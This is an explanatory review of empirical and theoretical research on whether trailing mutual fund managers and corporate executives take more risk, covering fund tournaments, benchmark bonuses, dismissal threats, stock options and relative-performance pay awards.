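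To isolate managers' decisions, Karoui and Meier calculated how volatile each fund would have been if it had kept its earlier portfolio. They call the difference between a fund's actual volatility and this buy-and-hold figure the volatility gap. Changes in buy-and-hold volatility alone accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in how funds' risk changed between the two halves of the year, and changes in the volatility gap alone accounted for about 33 percent. A fund's midyear rank had almost no relationship with the change in its volatility gap.

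One result did fit the prediction. Funds that ranked low at midyear had made trades before the end of June that raised their risk in the second half. Karoui and Meier suggest that some managers may have started gambling early, though the effect was again small, about 0.05 points for each tenth of the ranking. It is also unclear whether low returns led to the trades or the trades led to low returns, because both come from the same six months. A manager who bought volatile stocks in March may have ranked low in June because those stocks fell.

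Karoui and Meier acknowledge that managers may notice a passive rise in risk and choose to accept it. A trailing manager who wants more risk doesn't need to trade if falling prices have already raised the fund's risk, and their method would not count accepting that increase as a decision.

Cullen and colleagues tried to identify trades that managers made in order to change risk. For each of 3,142 funds from 1991 to 2006, they divided the portfolio into 20 groups of equal value, according to how much each stock added to the fund's risk. They classified a manager's trades as a deliberate increase in risk if the manager bought mainly from the riskiest groups and sold mainly from the safest. More funds deliberately reduced their tracking error than increased it, and neither choice was related to past performance. They found weak evidence that trailing funds traded to make their total returns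 less variable.

This seems to contradict Chevalier and Ellison, but the two studies examined mostly different years. Cullen and colleagues also combined trades from every quarter, while Chevalier and Ellison looked only at the last months of the year, when managers have the most reason to think about the final ranking. Combining the quarters could hide an effect that appears only near the end of the year.

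### What survives

The pattern that Brown and colleagues found in monthly returns is real, since both Busse and Goriaev and colleagues reproduced it. It is less clear whether trailing managers caused it by taking more risk. The best evidence that they did is Schwarz's corrected result and Chevalier and Ellison's comparison of portfolios. The evidence against a general and sizable effect is stronger, because the pattern reverses in some periods, appears in index funds and is nearly absent from managers' later trades. The effect may also have faded, since *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds that before 2000 low performers took more risk late in the year, but that they did not do so afterward.

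Recent daily data suggest that leading managers may be the ones who respond. Chen and colleagues grouped funds by investment style and compared their risk before and after the end of June in each year from 1999 to 2022. They defined leading funds as the top fifth, because inflows were markedly larger above that point. These funds reduced their annualized volatility by 0.421 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. Trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.337 points.

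Leading funds therefore cut risk by only 0.084 points more than trailing funds did, and the comparison with the middle group shows that trailing funds were not taking more risk. Leading funds cut risk more when their lead was larger and when Chen and colleagues measured the lead later in the year. A fund that was 10 percent ahead of the boundary of the top fifth at midyear reduced its volatility by 6.31 percent. Both results fit their model's prediction that leading funds lock in their lead. However, large leads are more likely to come from volatile portfolios, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well the study controlled for first-half risk.

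Their model does not explain why trailing funds became more cautious too. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with poor results may fear losing their jobs.

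## What drives fund managers' risk changes: investor money, contracts and dismissal

A fund manager who could be fired after a bad year has more to lose than the tournament account assumes. Whether he takes more risk depends on his chance of being fired, how much new money a good finish attracts and how his employer calculates his bonus.

Ma, Tang and Wang (2024) explain in *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* that investors pay an advisory company, which hires the fund manager and sets his pay. New money from investors therefore benefits the company first, and the manager gains only if the company shares that benefit with him.

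### Does investor money reward a gamble?

The 1996 study by Brown and colleagues assumed a convex flow-performance relationship. Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, argue that the relationship is a straight line. Economists usually measure flows as a percentage of each fund's assets and estimate one curve for all funds. If some funds have steep lines and others have shallow ones, combining them can produce a curve even though each fund's own line is straight.

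Suppose small, young funds grow by 2 percent for every point they are ahead of the average fund and shrink by 2 percent for every point they are behind it, while other funds grow or shrink by 0.5 percent per point. Suppose also that the small, young funds happened to do well this year, so they make up 80 percent of the funds that are 10 points ahead and 20 percent of those that are 10 points behind. The funds ahead then grow by 17 percent on average, and the funds behind shrink by 8 percent. The combined data look convex, although no fund has a convex payoff. When Spiegel and Zhang measured flows by changes in market share, which they consider less sensitive to such differences, they found no convexity.

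Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, disagree. Using records of actual purchases and withdrawals at American stock funds from 2000 to 2013, they found a curved relation between flows and performance both among small, young funds and among the rest, so mixing the two groups cannot be the whole explanation. They also found a curve when they used market shares. But the curve was convex only in its upper part. Flows responded strongly to performance among the worst and best funds, and only modestly in between.

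With this shape, investor money instead encourages funds that are already doing fairly well to gamble, and discourages those that are behind. Suppose funds at the bottom of the ranking lose 12 percent of their assets, funds a third of the way up lose 2 percent, funds two-thirds of the way up gain 2 percent and funds at the top gain 12 percent. If a fund a third of the way up takes an even chance of finishing at the bottom or two-thirds of the way up, it loses 5 percent on average instead of 2. If a fund two-thirds of the way up takes an even chance of finishing a third of the way up or at the top, it gains 5 percent on average instead of 2.

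*Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments* reports tournament behavior among fund managers from 1992 to 1999. Managers close behind the top funds had more incentive to raise risk than managers at the top, who tended to lock in their positions.

If managers take risks to attract investors' money, they should take less risk when investors reward high performance less. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000, when low performers also stopped taking extra risk late in the year. Many other things changed around 2000, so the timing alone is weak evidence. But the study also finds that when funds do well on average and their results are close together, high performers attract less money and low performers shift risk less.

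### Bonuses that depend on a benchmark

Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan look at managers' own pay in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*. They cite a 2016 study by Ma, Tang and Gómez, which found that more than 98 percent of managers had some variable pay. For more than 79 percent, it depended on the fund's return relative to a stated benchmark, such as a stock index. These managers earned a bonus for beating the benchmark but faced no penalty for falling short.

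Lee and colleagues model the bonus as proportional to

max(0, P − B),

where P is the fund's return for the year and B is the benchmark's. This is a convex payoff, but it isn't a rank-order prize. The bonus depends on the margin over the benchmark, and other managers' results do not affect it.

The table shows the expected value of max(0, P − B), in percentage points, for funds at different midyear positions. These values hold if the difference between the two returns over the rest of the year is normally distributed with a mean of zero.

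| Fund's position at midyear | Standard deviation of 5 points | Standard deviation of 10 points | Gain from more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points behind | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 points behind | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Level with the benchmark | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 points ahead | 10.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 |

A manager who is level with the benchmark gains the most from risk, because beating the benchmark adds to his bonus and falling short can't reduce it below zero. A manager far behind will probably get no bonus whether or not he takes more risk, and one far ahead has almost as much to lose as to gain.

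Lee and colleagues tested this prediction on 3,265 American stock funds from 2000 to 2013. They found that funds close to their benchmarks at midyear raised their risk the most, and that the increase was smaller the further a fund was above or below its benchmark. The pattern was strongest among managers whose contracts named a clear benchmark, and it was absent among managers without performance-based pay. It also disappeared when the researchers assigned each fund a benchmark at random. Once they accounted for distance from the benchmark, their measures of the incentive to attract investor money had no significant effect.

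This is good evidence that bonuses matter, since a general tendency for risk to change after good or bad results should appear under every type of contract. It is less certain that the contracts themselves caused the difference, because Lee and colleagues could match the funds of managers with and without performance pay only on characteristics they could observe. A company that wants bold managers may both offer bonuses and hire people who like risk.

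### Straying from the benchmark without becoming more volatile

A manager whose pay depends on beating a benchmark needs a return that differs from the benchmark's, and can pursue one without making the fund more volatile. Suppose the benchmark has a standard deviation of 16 points. A fund moves one for one with it and also has independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. The fund's total standard deviation is 16.8 points and its tracking error is 5. The manager then shifts to stocks that move only 0.8 points for each point of the benchmark, but holds fewer different stocks, so the independent variation rises to 10. Tracking error more than doubles, to 10.5 points, while total volatility falls slightly, to 16.2.

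In *Does Prior Performance Affect a Mutual Fund's Choice of Risk?*, Chen and Pennacchi (2009) examined data on more than 6,000 stock funds from 1962 to 2006. As funds' performance declined, their tracking error tended to rise, but the volatility of their total returns did not. The pattern was more common among managers who had been in their jobs longer. Many tests of the midyear tournament measure only total volatility, so they could miss this kind of risk-taking.

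However, the two studies of benchmarks disagree about which managers take more risk. Lee and colleagues find most of the risk-taking near the benchmark, which fits a bonus that grows with the margin of victory. Chen and Pennacchi find that risk-taking increases as performance gets worse, which is closer to the usual account of a trailing competitor.

### When a bad finish costs the manager his job

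In a simple tournament, the loser's prize is the same however badly the loser does, but a fund manager who does badly enough can be fired. Suppose a manager is 5 points below the median at midyear. He will earn a bonus if he finishes at least 5 points above it, and his company will fire him if he finishes more than 15 points below it. He is 10 points away from either outcome. If his relative return over the rest of the year has a standard deviation of 5 points, each outcome has a 2.3 percent chance. Doubling the standard deviation raises both chances to 15.9 percent, so he should take the extra risk only if the bonus is worth more to him than the job.

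Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that what drives managers' risk changes depends on the stock market. After a bad year for stocks, investors put little new money into funds, so even a top finish brings a small reward. Fund companies also close more of their weak funds and open fewer new ones, which makes dismissal more likely and another job harder to find. After a good year, the rewards are larger and job loss is less of a threat.

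Kempf and colleagues tested this with 18,924 annual observations of American funds from 1980 to 2003. They measured risk from funds' holdings, as Chevalier and Ellison had done. Trailing managers increased risk more than leading managers did in rising markets and less in falling markets. The differences grew with the size of the market's rise or fall. These results could help explain why earlier studies found opposite patterns in different periods.

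Smaller bonuses could explain why trailing managers stop gambling in a bad market, but not why they become more cautious than leaders. They would do that only if they had a reason to fear falling further behind. The threat of dismissal is an obvious one, although heavy withdrawals from the worst funds would have a similar effect.

Other evidence on market conditions is mixed. *Time-Varying Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Tay, 2008) finds that poor midyear performers raise risk only when economic activity is strong, which fits the argument of Kempf and colleagues. But *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds less risk-shifting by low performers when funds do well on average. The two results are hard to reconcile if funds do well on average mainly in rising markets.

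Fear of dismissal also no longer restrains a manager who already expects to lose his job. If the manager in the example were 25 points below the median, he would need to gain 10 points to keep his job. Doubling the standard deviation would then raise his chance of keeping it from 2.3 to 15.9 percent. Kempf and colleagues doubt that many managers think this way, because a catastrophic result could keep them from ever finding another job in the industry.

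*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* finds a roughly U-shaped relation in a large sample of managers. Those far ahead of their peers and those far behind both tended to raise their relative risk more than managers in the middle. A manager far ahead can have a setback without endangering his job, but one in the middle may not be able to. The U was more pronounced for younger managers, who face a greater risk of dismissal. Lee and colleagues also find that extremely poor performers increase risk, as do managers near the benchmark.

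### Models in which leaders take more risk

Some theorists predict that leading managers will take more risk than trailing ones. In Taylor's *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments* (2003), the prediction depends on whether managers have to beat a stock index or each other. Hallahan and Faff explain the reasoning in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*. Against an index, a manager who is ahead can buy the index and keep his lead, while a manager who is behind has to gamble. If two managers compete only against each other, the leader is more likely to gamble, because he can protect his lead by copying his rival's bet.

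*Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) reaches a similar result without managers having to guess what a rival will do. Its model has so many managers that none can affect the industry's average return. Each chooses between a risky stock and a riskless bond with the same expected return. Managers care little about risk itself, and investor money rises convexly with the difference between a fund's return and the average, so each manager wants to be as different from the average as possible.

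Suppose every fund started the year at 100 and the funds' values are now spread evenly between 90 and 110. The model then implies that managers with more than about 100.5 put everything into the stock and the others put everything into the bond, so the average fund has about 50 in the stock. The leading fund, worth 110, differs more from this average if it holds the stock (by 60) than if it holds the bond (by 50). The last fund, worth 90, differs more if it holds the bond (by 50) than if it holds the stock (by 40).

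Every manager in this model bets on a return that differs from the average, but trailing managers do so by holding a safe portfolio. They would look cautious if risk were measured by total volatility. The result holds only if the flow-performance relationship is convex enough to outweigh managers' dislike of risk. Basak and Makarov find that more risk-averse managers almost ignore their midyear position. If investors also withdraw money quickly from the worst funds, as Yadav and Covachev find, the model's reasoning does not hold for trailing managers.

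Hallahan and Faff tested Taylor's predictions on Australian retirement funds from 1989 to 2001. Funds behind a stock index tended to raise risk, as did funds ahead of the median fund. Both results fit Taylor's model, but the first was clearest when they treated the calendar year as the contest, and the second when they used the Australian tax year, which ends in June. They also used monthly returns and compared groups of leading and trailing funds much as Brown and colleagues did, so sorting bias and shared movements in stock prices could affect both results.

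Managers also compete with colleagues at the same company, or fund family. Ma and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Kempf and Ruenzi, which found that trailing managers raised risk more than leading ones in large families, while leading managers raised it more in small families. This fits the idea that a leader can match the bets of a few rivals but not of many, though it doesn't show that leaders were copying anyone.

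### Leading and trailing funds from 1999 to 2022

Chen and colleagues' daily data give little support to either kind of gambling, since leading and trailing funds both cut risk slightly more than middle funds did. Excluding the 2008 financial crisis, volatility fell from the first half of the year to the second by 1.981 points among middle funds, about 2.40 points among leading funds and about 2.32 points among trailing funds. Average volatility was 20 percent.

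Leading funds differ greatly from one another, which their average does not show. The next table gives the change in volatility relative to the middle group. Chen and colleagues compared volatility in January to June with volatility from each starting month to the end of the year, and ranked funds just before that month began.

| Fund's rank within its style | From July | From October | From December |
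|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 to 20 percent | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Top 5 to 10 percent | +0.01 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
| Top 5 percent | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.27 |

At midyear, only the top 5 percent of funds cut their risk noticeably more than the middle group. By December, the next 5 percent were doing so too. The lock-in model predicts this, because a smaller lead is safe when rivals have less time to catch up.

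The leads were usually small. Half of the leading funds were less than 1.53 points above the boundary of the top fifth at midyear, and only one in twenty was more than 3.35 points above it. Hardly any fund therefore had the 10-point lead used in the estimate of a 6.31-point cut.

Trailing funds also cut risk more when they were further behind, the opposite of what they would do in a last attempt to catch up. But reversion to the mean could produce cuts at both ends of the ranking, and Chen and colleagues did not control for volatility in the first half, though they did control for style, year and the 2008 crisis. They argue that managers cut risk deliberately, citing the fact that the cuts grew faster with distance among leaders than among trailing funds. Results from the later months support their argument, since the extra cut among leading funds roughly doubled, to 0.821 points in December,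 while the extra cut among trailing funds became too small to distinguish from zero.

### What risk-shifting costs investors

Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, studied what happened to investors after funds changed their risk. For each of 2,335 American stock funds, they calculated how volatile the latest portfolio would have been over the previous three years, then subtracted the fund's actual volatility over those years. A positive difference means the fund now holds a riskier portfolio than it used to.

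Funds that had raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points went on to earn 2.6 percent a year less than their exposure to the market and to common investment styles would predict. Funds with stable risk fell short by 0.7 percent, a difference of about $190 a year on a $10,000 investment. Funds that had reduced their risk did about as well as the stable ones.

Funds that took extra risk by concentrating on a few companies or industries did much worse afterward, but those that only increased their exposure to the whole market did not do significantly worse. Concentration is more useful to a manager trying to overtake other funds, because rivals are also exposed to the market.

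The gamble did improve a fund's chance of finishing near the top.

| Finish over the next 12 months | Funds that raised risk most | Funds with stable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Top 10 percent | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Bottom 10 percent | 17.7% | 7.1% |

Funds that raised risk were three times as likely to reach the top 1 percent, where they could attract a lot of new money, but their investors earned lower returns on average.

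Huang and colleagues did not limit their comparison to managers who were behind or had a particular bonus contract. They conclude that the poor returns reflect either weak managers or a conflict between managers' interests and investors', but their comparison cannot fully separate the two. Trading costs are an unlikely explanation because the poor returns were concentrated in funds that traded relatively little.

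Lee and colleagues used the same method to estimate that risk-shifting in response to managers' contracts costs investors about $26 billion a year. If the managers who shift risk are also weaker managers, changing their contracts would save investors only part of that money.

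## Stock options and promotion prizes in executive pay

The bonus that Lee and colleagues studied works like a call option, because it pays for every point above a benchmark and deducts nothing for points below it. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. If the strike price is 100 and the share rises to 130, the owner can buy at 100, sell at 130 and keep 30. If the share falls to 70, the owner lets the option lapse and loses nothing.

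By the end of the 1990s, options made up about half the pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies (Shue and Townsend, 2017, *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*). Options can reward an executive for taking risk even if the company has no rivals. Executives also compete for promotion, better jobs elsewhere and awards based on their company's rank, all of which depend on how others perform.

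### Why volatility makes an option valuable

Suppose a share trades at 100 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 20. An option with a strike price of 100 then pays either 20 or nothing, for an average of 10. If the share moves by 40 instead, the option pays 40 or nothing, for an average of 20. This mean-preserving spread doubles the option's average payoff but leaves the share's average price at 100, so shareholders gain nothing on average.

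Executives' options usually last for years, and companies often value them with the Black–Scholes formula, which uses the share price, the strike price, the time left, interest rates, dividends and volatility. In an example that Shue and Townsend adapt from earlier work, 28,128 ten-year options on a $100 share are worth $1 million under the formula if the share's annual volatility is 32 percent, and about $1.15 million if it is 40 percent.

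### Why an executive with options may still play safe

These calculations leave out the executive's attitude to risk. An investor can spread money over hundreds of companies, but much of an executive's wealth depends on one.

Suppose an executive has one option and 50 in outside wealth. His utility is the logarithm of his total wealth, so a loss hurts him more than an equal gain helps. The last column of the table gives the sure amount he would value as much as the gamble. When there are two equally likely outcomes, this amount is the square root of their product.

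| Strike price | Share moves by | Wealth after a rise | Wealth after a fall | Average wealth | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 59.2 |
| 100 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 67.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 100 | 98.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 140 | 60 | 100 | 91.7 |

With a strike price of 100, the executive prefers the larger move, because the option pays nothing after a fall of any size. With a strike price of 50, he prefers the smaller move, because the option is valuable enough that he shares fully in both gains and losses, so the larger move only makes his wealth less certain. His preference switches at a strike price of exactly 70.

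Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, gave a general account of when pay makes people more willing to take risk. Let x be the result that the executive controls, such as the share price, and f(x) the wealth he ends up with. Let A(w) be his risk aversion at wealth w, which measures how much he dislikes a small gamble there. The pay schedule changes his risk aversion, compared with that of someone who simply receives x, by

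−f″(x)/f′(x) + [A(f(x)) − A(x)] + [f′(x) − 1] × A(f(x)).

Here f′(x) is the slope of the schedule and f″(x) is the rate at which the slope changes. The first term is the convexity effect, which lowers risk aversion where the schedule curves upward. The second is the translation effect, which arises because pay changes the executive's wealth, and he may mind risk more or less at the new level. The third is the magnification effect, which raises risk aversion if his wealth moves by more than one unit for each unit of x. In the example with a strike price of 50, his wealth equals the share price in every outcome, so all three terms are zero and he dislikes volatility as much as an owner of one share would.

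Ross proved that no schedule makes every executive more willing to take risk. If a schedule slopes upward at some result x and pays something other than x there, an executive could be extremely risk-averse at wealth f(x) but hardly risk-averse at wealth x. For him the sum in the formula is positive, however sharply the schedule curves, so the schedule makes him less willing to take risk. A board therefore needs to know the executive's wealth and tastes, as well as the contract, to tell whether the contract will encourage risk.

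### Executives whose options are worthless

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets he controls and can keep changing their volatility. His best strategy leaves the assets' final value either far above the option's strike price or far below it. As the assets' value falls toward zero, the volatility he chooses rises without limit.

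In other circumstances, he may choose less volatility than he would with his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce it. In a variation on the earlier example with a strike price of 72, the smaller move pays 48 or 8 per option, and the larger move pays 68 or nothing. An executive with one option prefers the larger move, which is worth as much to him as a sure 76.8, compared with 75.4 for the smaller. With two options, he prefers the smaller move (98.2, compared with 96.4). The second option doubles both the extra gain and the extra loss from the larger move, and the loss matters more because it comes when he is poorer.

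An executive with stock options is behind when the share price is far below the strike price. If the strike price is 130 and the share trades at 100, his option pays nothing if the price moves by 20 in either direction, but pays 10 if it rises by 40. Like a trailing competitor, he has little to lose from a gamble that fails. Carpenter's results imply that he may gamble heavily, but also that a board cannot count on more options to make him take more risk. Her model leaves out the threat of dismissal, which could restrain him as it restrains fund managers.

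An executive whose options have gained a lot of value may cut risk like a tournament leader protecting a lead, but he does so because he is risk-averse. A risk-neutral executive would never prefer less volatility at the same average share price, whereas a risk-neutral leader in a two-person tournament would prefer less volatility at the same average performance. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes a study which found that chief executives took large risks when they were beginning to accumulate options and became more cautious as the options gained value, although new grants still encouraged some risk-taking.

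### What happened when option grants jumped

The effect of options on risk-taking is hard to measure because boards consider risk when granting them. A company with promising but risky projects may grant more options to encourage its chief executive to pursue them, but its shares would have become more volatile even without the options. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* finds that boards also reduced managers' exposure to the share price when their companies unexpectedly faced a greater danger of very bad outcomes.

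Shue and Townsend looked for increases in option grants whose timing was unrelated to a company's plans. They used data on chief executives of about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1992 to 2010. Many boards set option pay in cycles of two or more years. Under a fixed-value plan, the executive receives options worth the same amount each year of the cycle, and the amount usually jumps when a new cycle starts. Different companies start their cycles in different years.

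A board might start a new cycle early for reasons connected with risk, so Shue and Townsend used the length of an executive's previous cycle to predict when the next would begin. For example, an executive whose cycles started in 1990 and 1992 should start another in 1994. In the predicted years, the value of new grants grew by about 14 percent more than in other years, and volatility, typically 29 percent, rose by about 1.6 percentage points more. Volatility did not rise significantly in predicted years when the grant did not grow, which suggests that the options, rather than some other event on the same schedule, caused the increase.

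Their second method used fixed-number plans, which give the executive the same number of options each year. If the share price doubles, each new option with a strike price equal to the current share price is worth twice as much, and so is the whole grant. Under a fixed-value plan, the grant's value would stay the same. When an industry's shares rise, executives on fixed-number plans therefore get larger raises in option pay than executives on fixed-value plans, through no decision of their own. Shue and Townsend compared how volatility changed in the two groups.

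Across both methods, a 10 percent increase in new options raised volatility by 2.8 to 4.2 percent. Borrowing accounted for nearly half of that rise. For example, suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has no debt. If its business gains or loses 100, its shares move by 10 percent. If it had first borrowed 500 and bought back half of its shares, the remaining shares would be worth 500, and the same gain or loss would move them by 20 percent. Total investment did not change significantly, so there is little sign that executives launched bolder projects.

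The effect was three to five times as large when new options made up a large share of an executive's total options as when they made up a small share. This fits the theory that executives who already hold many options have more reason for caution. Shue and Townsend warn that their estimates apply to moderate increases, of perhaps 10 to 15 percent, and that very large grants could reduce risk-taking. They also note that the average volatility of large companies stayed about level as option pay grew, so other forces must have worked in the opposite direction.

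*Swinging for the fences* (2007) finds that chief executives with many options invested more and produced more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. Options could encourage such bets. If the share price and strike price are both 100, a bet with an even chance of moving the share price to 125 or 55 lowers the average share price to 90 but raises the option's average payoff from zero to 12.5. But companies that grant many options may differ from others in ways that also produce big losses, so this is weaker evidence of causation than Shue and Townsend's.

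### When options became less attractive to companies

Until 2005, most American companies reported an option's cost as the share price minus the strike price on the day they granted it. These prices were usually equal, making the reported cost zero. A new accounting rule, FAS 123R, then required companies to report an estimate of the option's full value, and many cut their option grants sharply.

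If options encourage risk, the companies that had used them most should have become less risky. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) found no such effect, but Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang found a clear one in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*. They report that after the change, total risk fell by about 8 percent more at the companies whose earnings the rule threatened most than at the rest. The 8 percent is probably in percentage points, because they also describe the declines in various kinds of risk as 19 to 28 percent of the earlier averages for those risks.

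The two studies measured risk differently. Hayes and colleagues used the volatility of share prices, which also depends on the market and other things outside an executive's control. Carline and colleagues treated each company as a portfolio of business lines and estimated the mix's risk from the share prices of companies that operate in only one line. Executives at the affected companies opened safer lines and closed riskier ones without changing how much they invested overall. The new lines had poorer growth prospects, so Carline and colleagues conclude that the caution hurt shareholders.

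Both studies share a problem, because many companies replaced options with shares that executives receive only if they meet a performance target, and those awards are also convex. Shue and Townsend point out that this makes the rule a poor test of what happens when options disappear, and that a rule affecting every company at once leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Their own method avoids both problems. They find an effect in the same direction as Carline and colleagues do, but they find it largely in borrowing, while Carline and colleagues find it largely in the choice of businesses.

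Carline and colleagues also list studies in which options were associated with lower risk, including Lewellen (2006) and Brick, Palmon and Wald (2012). Given Ross's proof, the effect of options could really differ among executives. The best evidence comes from Shue and Townsend, who found that moderate increases in options raised risk on average in the companies they studied.

### Convex pay without a contest

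Stock options and tournament prizes can both reward risk, but they differ. Suppose two companies' shares trade at 100. The chief executive of one company holds an option with a strike price of 100, and he would also win a fixed prize if his company's shares outperformed the other's.

| His company's return | Rival's return | Option pays | Rank prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | −30% | 0 | Won |
| +20% | +30% | 20 | Lost |
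| +31% | +30% | 31 | Won |
| +80% | +30% | 80 | Won |

An executive's stock option pays more for every further rise in his company's share price, whatever the rival's shares do. The prize for rank is the same whether his shares return 31 percent or 80 percent, if either return would beat the rival's.

Stock options and promotion prizes therefore reward different kinds of risk. Any added volatility makes an option more valuable, even if it comes from exposure to the whole market. An executive trying to overtake a rival for promotion, like a trailing fund manager, needs a bet that the rival has not made.

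### Competing to become chief executive

Lazear and Rosen explained a president's large salary as a prize that vice-presidents compete for. In *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies*, Kini and Williams (2012) measured that prize by the pay gap between the chief executive and the next layer of managers. Companies with larger gaps were riskier. They spent more on research, concentrated on fewer lines of business and borrowed more, but spent less on physical assets such as factories. In a 2011 working paper, Kini and Williams also found that financial companies with larger gaps were riskier.

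When several vice-presidents compete for one job, fewer than half can win, so they have a reason to take risks even if they are equally able and none of them is behind.

The pay gap measures such a contest imperfectly. It does not show which vice-president is ahead or whether the board has already chosen a successor. Also, a risky company may have to pay its chief executive more, in which case risk would cause the gap.

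### Competing for a better-paid company

Chief executives cannot be promoted within their own company, but they can move to another or use the prospect of moving to get a raise. Coles, Li and Wang (2018), in *Industry Tournament Incentives*, measured this prize as the gap between a chief executive's pay and that of the second-highest-paid chief executive in the same industry. They did not use the highest pay because one unusual year can inflate it. From 1992 to 2005, the median gap was $14.3 million, about seven times the median chief executive's pay.

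In their model, the chief executive who already has the best-paid job prefers less risk, while one trying to get that job prefers more. The data fit the second prediction. When the pay gap was one standard deviation larger, the variance of a company's share returns in the following year was higher by about 13 percent of its average. Research spending and borrowing were also higher. The relation was stronger where chief executives moved between companies more easily.

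Coles, Li and Wang tried to isolate the effect of the prize using changes in pay at other companies, which a chief executive's own board barely controls. But their measure combines the size of the prize with the executive's position. A poorly paid chief executive has a large pay gap by definition, even if the company's results are excellent. The study is therefore better evidence that large prizes are associated with risk-taking than that executives gamble because their companies are behind.

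Abdoh (2023), in *Industry tournament incentives and differential risk taking*, finds that larger pay gaps increase exposure to market-wide risk more than risk specific to the company. Nguyen, Suardi and Zhao (2025), in *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk*, studied how much American financial companies contributed to systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution spreads to others, from 1992 to 2021. When the pay gap was larger by one standard deviation, a company's contribution was higher by 36 or 49 percent of the average, depending on how extreme a loss they considered. They attribute 30 to 50 percent of this effect to activities that make financial companies rise and fall together.

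Shared bets make more sense if companies hire chief executives whose companies' shares have risen a lot in absolute terms, even if the whole market rose too, because the industry prize would then work partly like an option.

Executives can also respond to a large prize without gambling. *Industry Tournament Incentives and Corporate Hedging Policies* (2021) finds that as the pay gap grows, companies hedge more, meaning they take positions that offset some of their risks. *The Dark Side of Industry Tournament Incentives* finds that companies whose chief executives face larger gaps manipulate their reported earnings more.

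### Awards for beating other companies

Some contracts are much closer to a rank-order tournament because they award shares according to how a company's total shareholder return (TSR, the change in its share price plus dividends) ranks among a group of other companies. Hvide thought that the danger of gambling might explain why companies rarely paid executives for relative performance, but such awards have since become common. NASPP's *Understanding the Nuances of Relative TSR Awards* (2025) reports that 64 percent of companies granting performance-based awards use relative TSR awards, up from 30 percent in 2007. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Report* (2025) finds that their use is still growing.

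Most of these plans have several prize levels. According to Compensation Advisory Partners' *Turning Stock Prices into Performance Prizes in the S&P 500* (2025), the most common scale starts to pay at the 25th percentile, where a company is ahead of a quarter of its group. It pays the target award at the 50th percentile and the maximum at the 75th.

Suppose such a scale pays 50 percent of the target at the 25th percentile, 100 percent at the 50th and 200 percent at the 75th, and rises in a straight line between those points. A chief executive can either hold the company's current position or take a gamble that is equally likely to move the company up or down 20 percentiles.

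| Current percentile | Payout from holding position | Average payout from gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 0% | 40% |
| 30th | 60% | 50% |
| 50th | 100% | 120% |
| 80th | 200% | 170% |

Whether being behind encourages an executive to take risks depends on where the next prize begins. As in a simple tournament, the executive at the 20th percentile takes risks and the one at the 80th protects his position. But the executive at the 30th percentile should play safe even though he is also behind most of the group, because a setback would make him lose the whole award.

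*From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that a third of companies limit the payout when their shareholders have lost money, nearly always to 100 percent of the target. With this safeguard, the executive at the 50th percentile would receive 80 percent on average by gambling, instead of 120, and so would do better not to gamble.

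Wruck and Wu (2022), in *Relative Versus Absolute Performance Evaluation and CEO Decision-Making*, used data from 1998 to 2014 to study companies that switched between targets based on their own results and targets relative to other companies' results. After a switch to relative targets, measures of company-specific risk rose by as much as 34.8 percent of their earlier average, compared with companies that did not switch. After a switch the other way, they fell by as much as 19.8 percent. Companies that adopted relative targets also moved further from their industry's usual financial and investment policies, and their share prices followed the industry less closely.

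These results help separate the effects of rank-based pay from those of convex pay. Convex schedules were more common among absolute plans (48 percent) than relative ones (41 percent), and Wruck and Wu found that convexity did not explain the difference in risk. The rise in company-specific risk also fits an executive's incentive to finish ahead of rivals. However, boards chose when to switch, and a board that wanted an unusual strategy might have changed the contract to suit it. Wruck and Wu found no effect when they treated each switch as if it had happened a year earlier, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

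Do, Zhang and Zuo (2022), in *Rocking the boat*, directly tested the prediction that trailing competitors take more risk. Companies that trailed their peers partway through the evaluation period took more risk in the rest of it than companies that were ahead. The difference was larger near the end of the period and when winning mattered more to the chief executive.

As with mutual funds, share prices become more volatile after they fall, which can produce this pattern. But that effect alone would not explain why the difference depends on the deadline or the importance of winning. The study by Do and colleagues therefore provides the most direct evidence in executive pay that being behind encourages risk.

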